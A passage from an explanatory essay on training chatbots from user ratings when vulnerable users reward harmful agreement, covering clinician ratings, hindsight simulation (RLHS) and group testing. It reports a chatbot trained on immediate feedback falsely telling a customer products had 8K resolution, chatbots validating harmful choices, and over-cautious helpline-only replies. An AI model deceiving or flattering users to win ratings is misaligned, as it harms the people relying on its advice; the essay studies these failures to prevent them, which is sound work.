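Real gameable users may well give S a negative reward. Someone who wants permission to drink, for example, might give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that refuses it. The simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest that this could happen, because dependent users gave low ratings to firm advice and the lowest-rated conversations became thumbs-downs. If gameable users gave S a reward of −1 and the developer ignored their reward for H, H would still lead by 1, as before. The simulations did not test a rule that kept these users' thumbs-downs but ignored their thumbs-ups.

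Such a rule would also distort the reward model. If people who write in a certain way can give only negative ratings, the model learns to predict low scores for all their conversations. That alone does no harm when the developer compares replies to the same message, but the model also gets many examples of what these users dislike and none of what they find helpful. A reviewer could catch a thumbs-down for good advice by checking each complaint before it enters the training data, but the reviewer would then be doing most of the judging.

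### Asking clinicians to judge

Another option is to keep the conversations but have clinicians rate the replies instead of the users. This would train the model to favour S, which exclusion alone does not. If clinicians' ratings gave S a lead of 1 over H, H's starting rate of 1% would fall to less than one in 10,000 with β at 0.2.

The detector's mistakes would also matter less, because a false alarm would take some of a clinician's time but the developer would not lose the conversation. If a clinician read one conversation from each of the 6,700 flagged users, at five minutes each, the work would take about 560 hours, or 14 working weeks. A large company could afford that. It could not have clinicians read every conversation, so it would have to train a reward model on a sample of their judgements, and the chatbot might exploit that model's errors.

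Clinicians also have to judge replies from the text, so they may not know whether a user followed the advice or what happened if she did. Careful clinicians may also favour cautious replies that she finds cold. The method requires strangers to read some of the most private conversations on the service, so it would need her clear consent.

### Waiting for the outcome

Users might give more useful ratings if they knew how things had turned out. A customer who thanks a chatbot for booking her flight would probably lower her rating if she found at the airport that the booking was wrong. *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to train on such hindsight without waiting for real consequences.

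A user's foresight value is how well she expects things to go after talking to the chatbot, and the hindsight value is how well they will go according to a separate simulation. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making her too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value, because the simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims as evidence about the world. Even an inaccurate simulation doesn't reward the chatbot for misleading her about the facts, although it may still reward the wrong advice.

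The main experiment took place in a simulated shop, where a larger language model played a customer deciding whether to buy one of three products. Only the chatbot could see the products' features, so the customer had to ask about them. In one version, the customer compared two chatbots' services immediately. In the other, she first found out whether the product met her needs. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' results got worse. In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two of the three had it, while the one trained on the later feedback admitted that none did.

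Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots with 200 people, who played customers with specific requirements. Utility was −1 for buying a product that did not meet their requirements, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
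| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers liked the two chatbots about equally at the end of the conversation, so a thumbs-up button then would hardly have distinguished them. The method also doesn't require the developer to identify vulnerable users, so it needs no risk scores and avoids the mistakes a detector would make.

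But a shop is an easy case, because the customer quickly finds out whether a television has 8K resolution. The harm from encouraging someone to drink may take years to appear, and it has other causes as well. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with several stages and complicated causes would need more adaptable simulations. Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as good. A gambler who happened to win might be happy with bad advice even in hindsight, and a person who depends on the chatbot might see their growing dependence as a benefit.

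A company could ask real users to rate a conversation again a month later. The users whom the advice harmed most might be the least likely to answer, so the delayed ratings would have a selection bias of their own. Delayed ratings would probably work best for advice with a clear result, such as a booking, a repair or a purchase.

### Testing each group of users

A developer can test the finished chatbot separately with each group that might be at risk, whatever feedback it was trained on. If a tester sees no harmful replies in 300 conversations with a group, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To get 300 conversations from a group that makes up 0.15% of users, she would need a random sample of about 200,000 users, assuming one conversation per person. Recruiting volunteers from the group or writing conversations that resemble theirs takes much less work.

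Common Sense Media, an outside group, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced the teen version, and child psychiatrists helped judge the replies on mental health. Daily Sabah's *ChatGPT for Teens deemed ‘unacceptable risk’ to children* reports that newly created accounts linked to parents sent no alerts, even when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active. The testers said OpenAI had confirmed beforehand that the features had fully launched.

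New test accounts have no history, so they can't reveal behaviour that depends on months of stored memories. A developer could include such memories in its own tests, and should check whether the replies are useful as well as safe. A chatbot that answers every sad message with a helpline number would do well on a test that counted only harmful replies, but be of little use to someone who wanted to talk about a bad day at school.

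The same kind of test could show what exclusion does. Williams and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could train four chatbots on simulated feedback: one with everyone's ratings, one without gameable users' ratings, one without those users' conversations, and one using a detector that misses a tenth of those users. They could then compare how each chatbot treats new gameable users, including some whose topics never appeared in training. The comparison would show which row of the earlier table a trained model comes closest to, but simulated users would not settle how real people behave.
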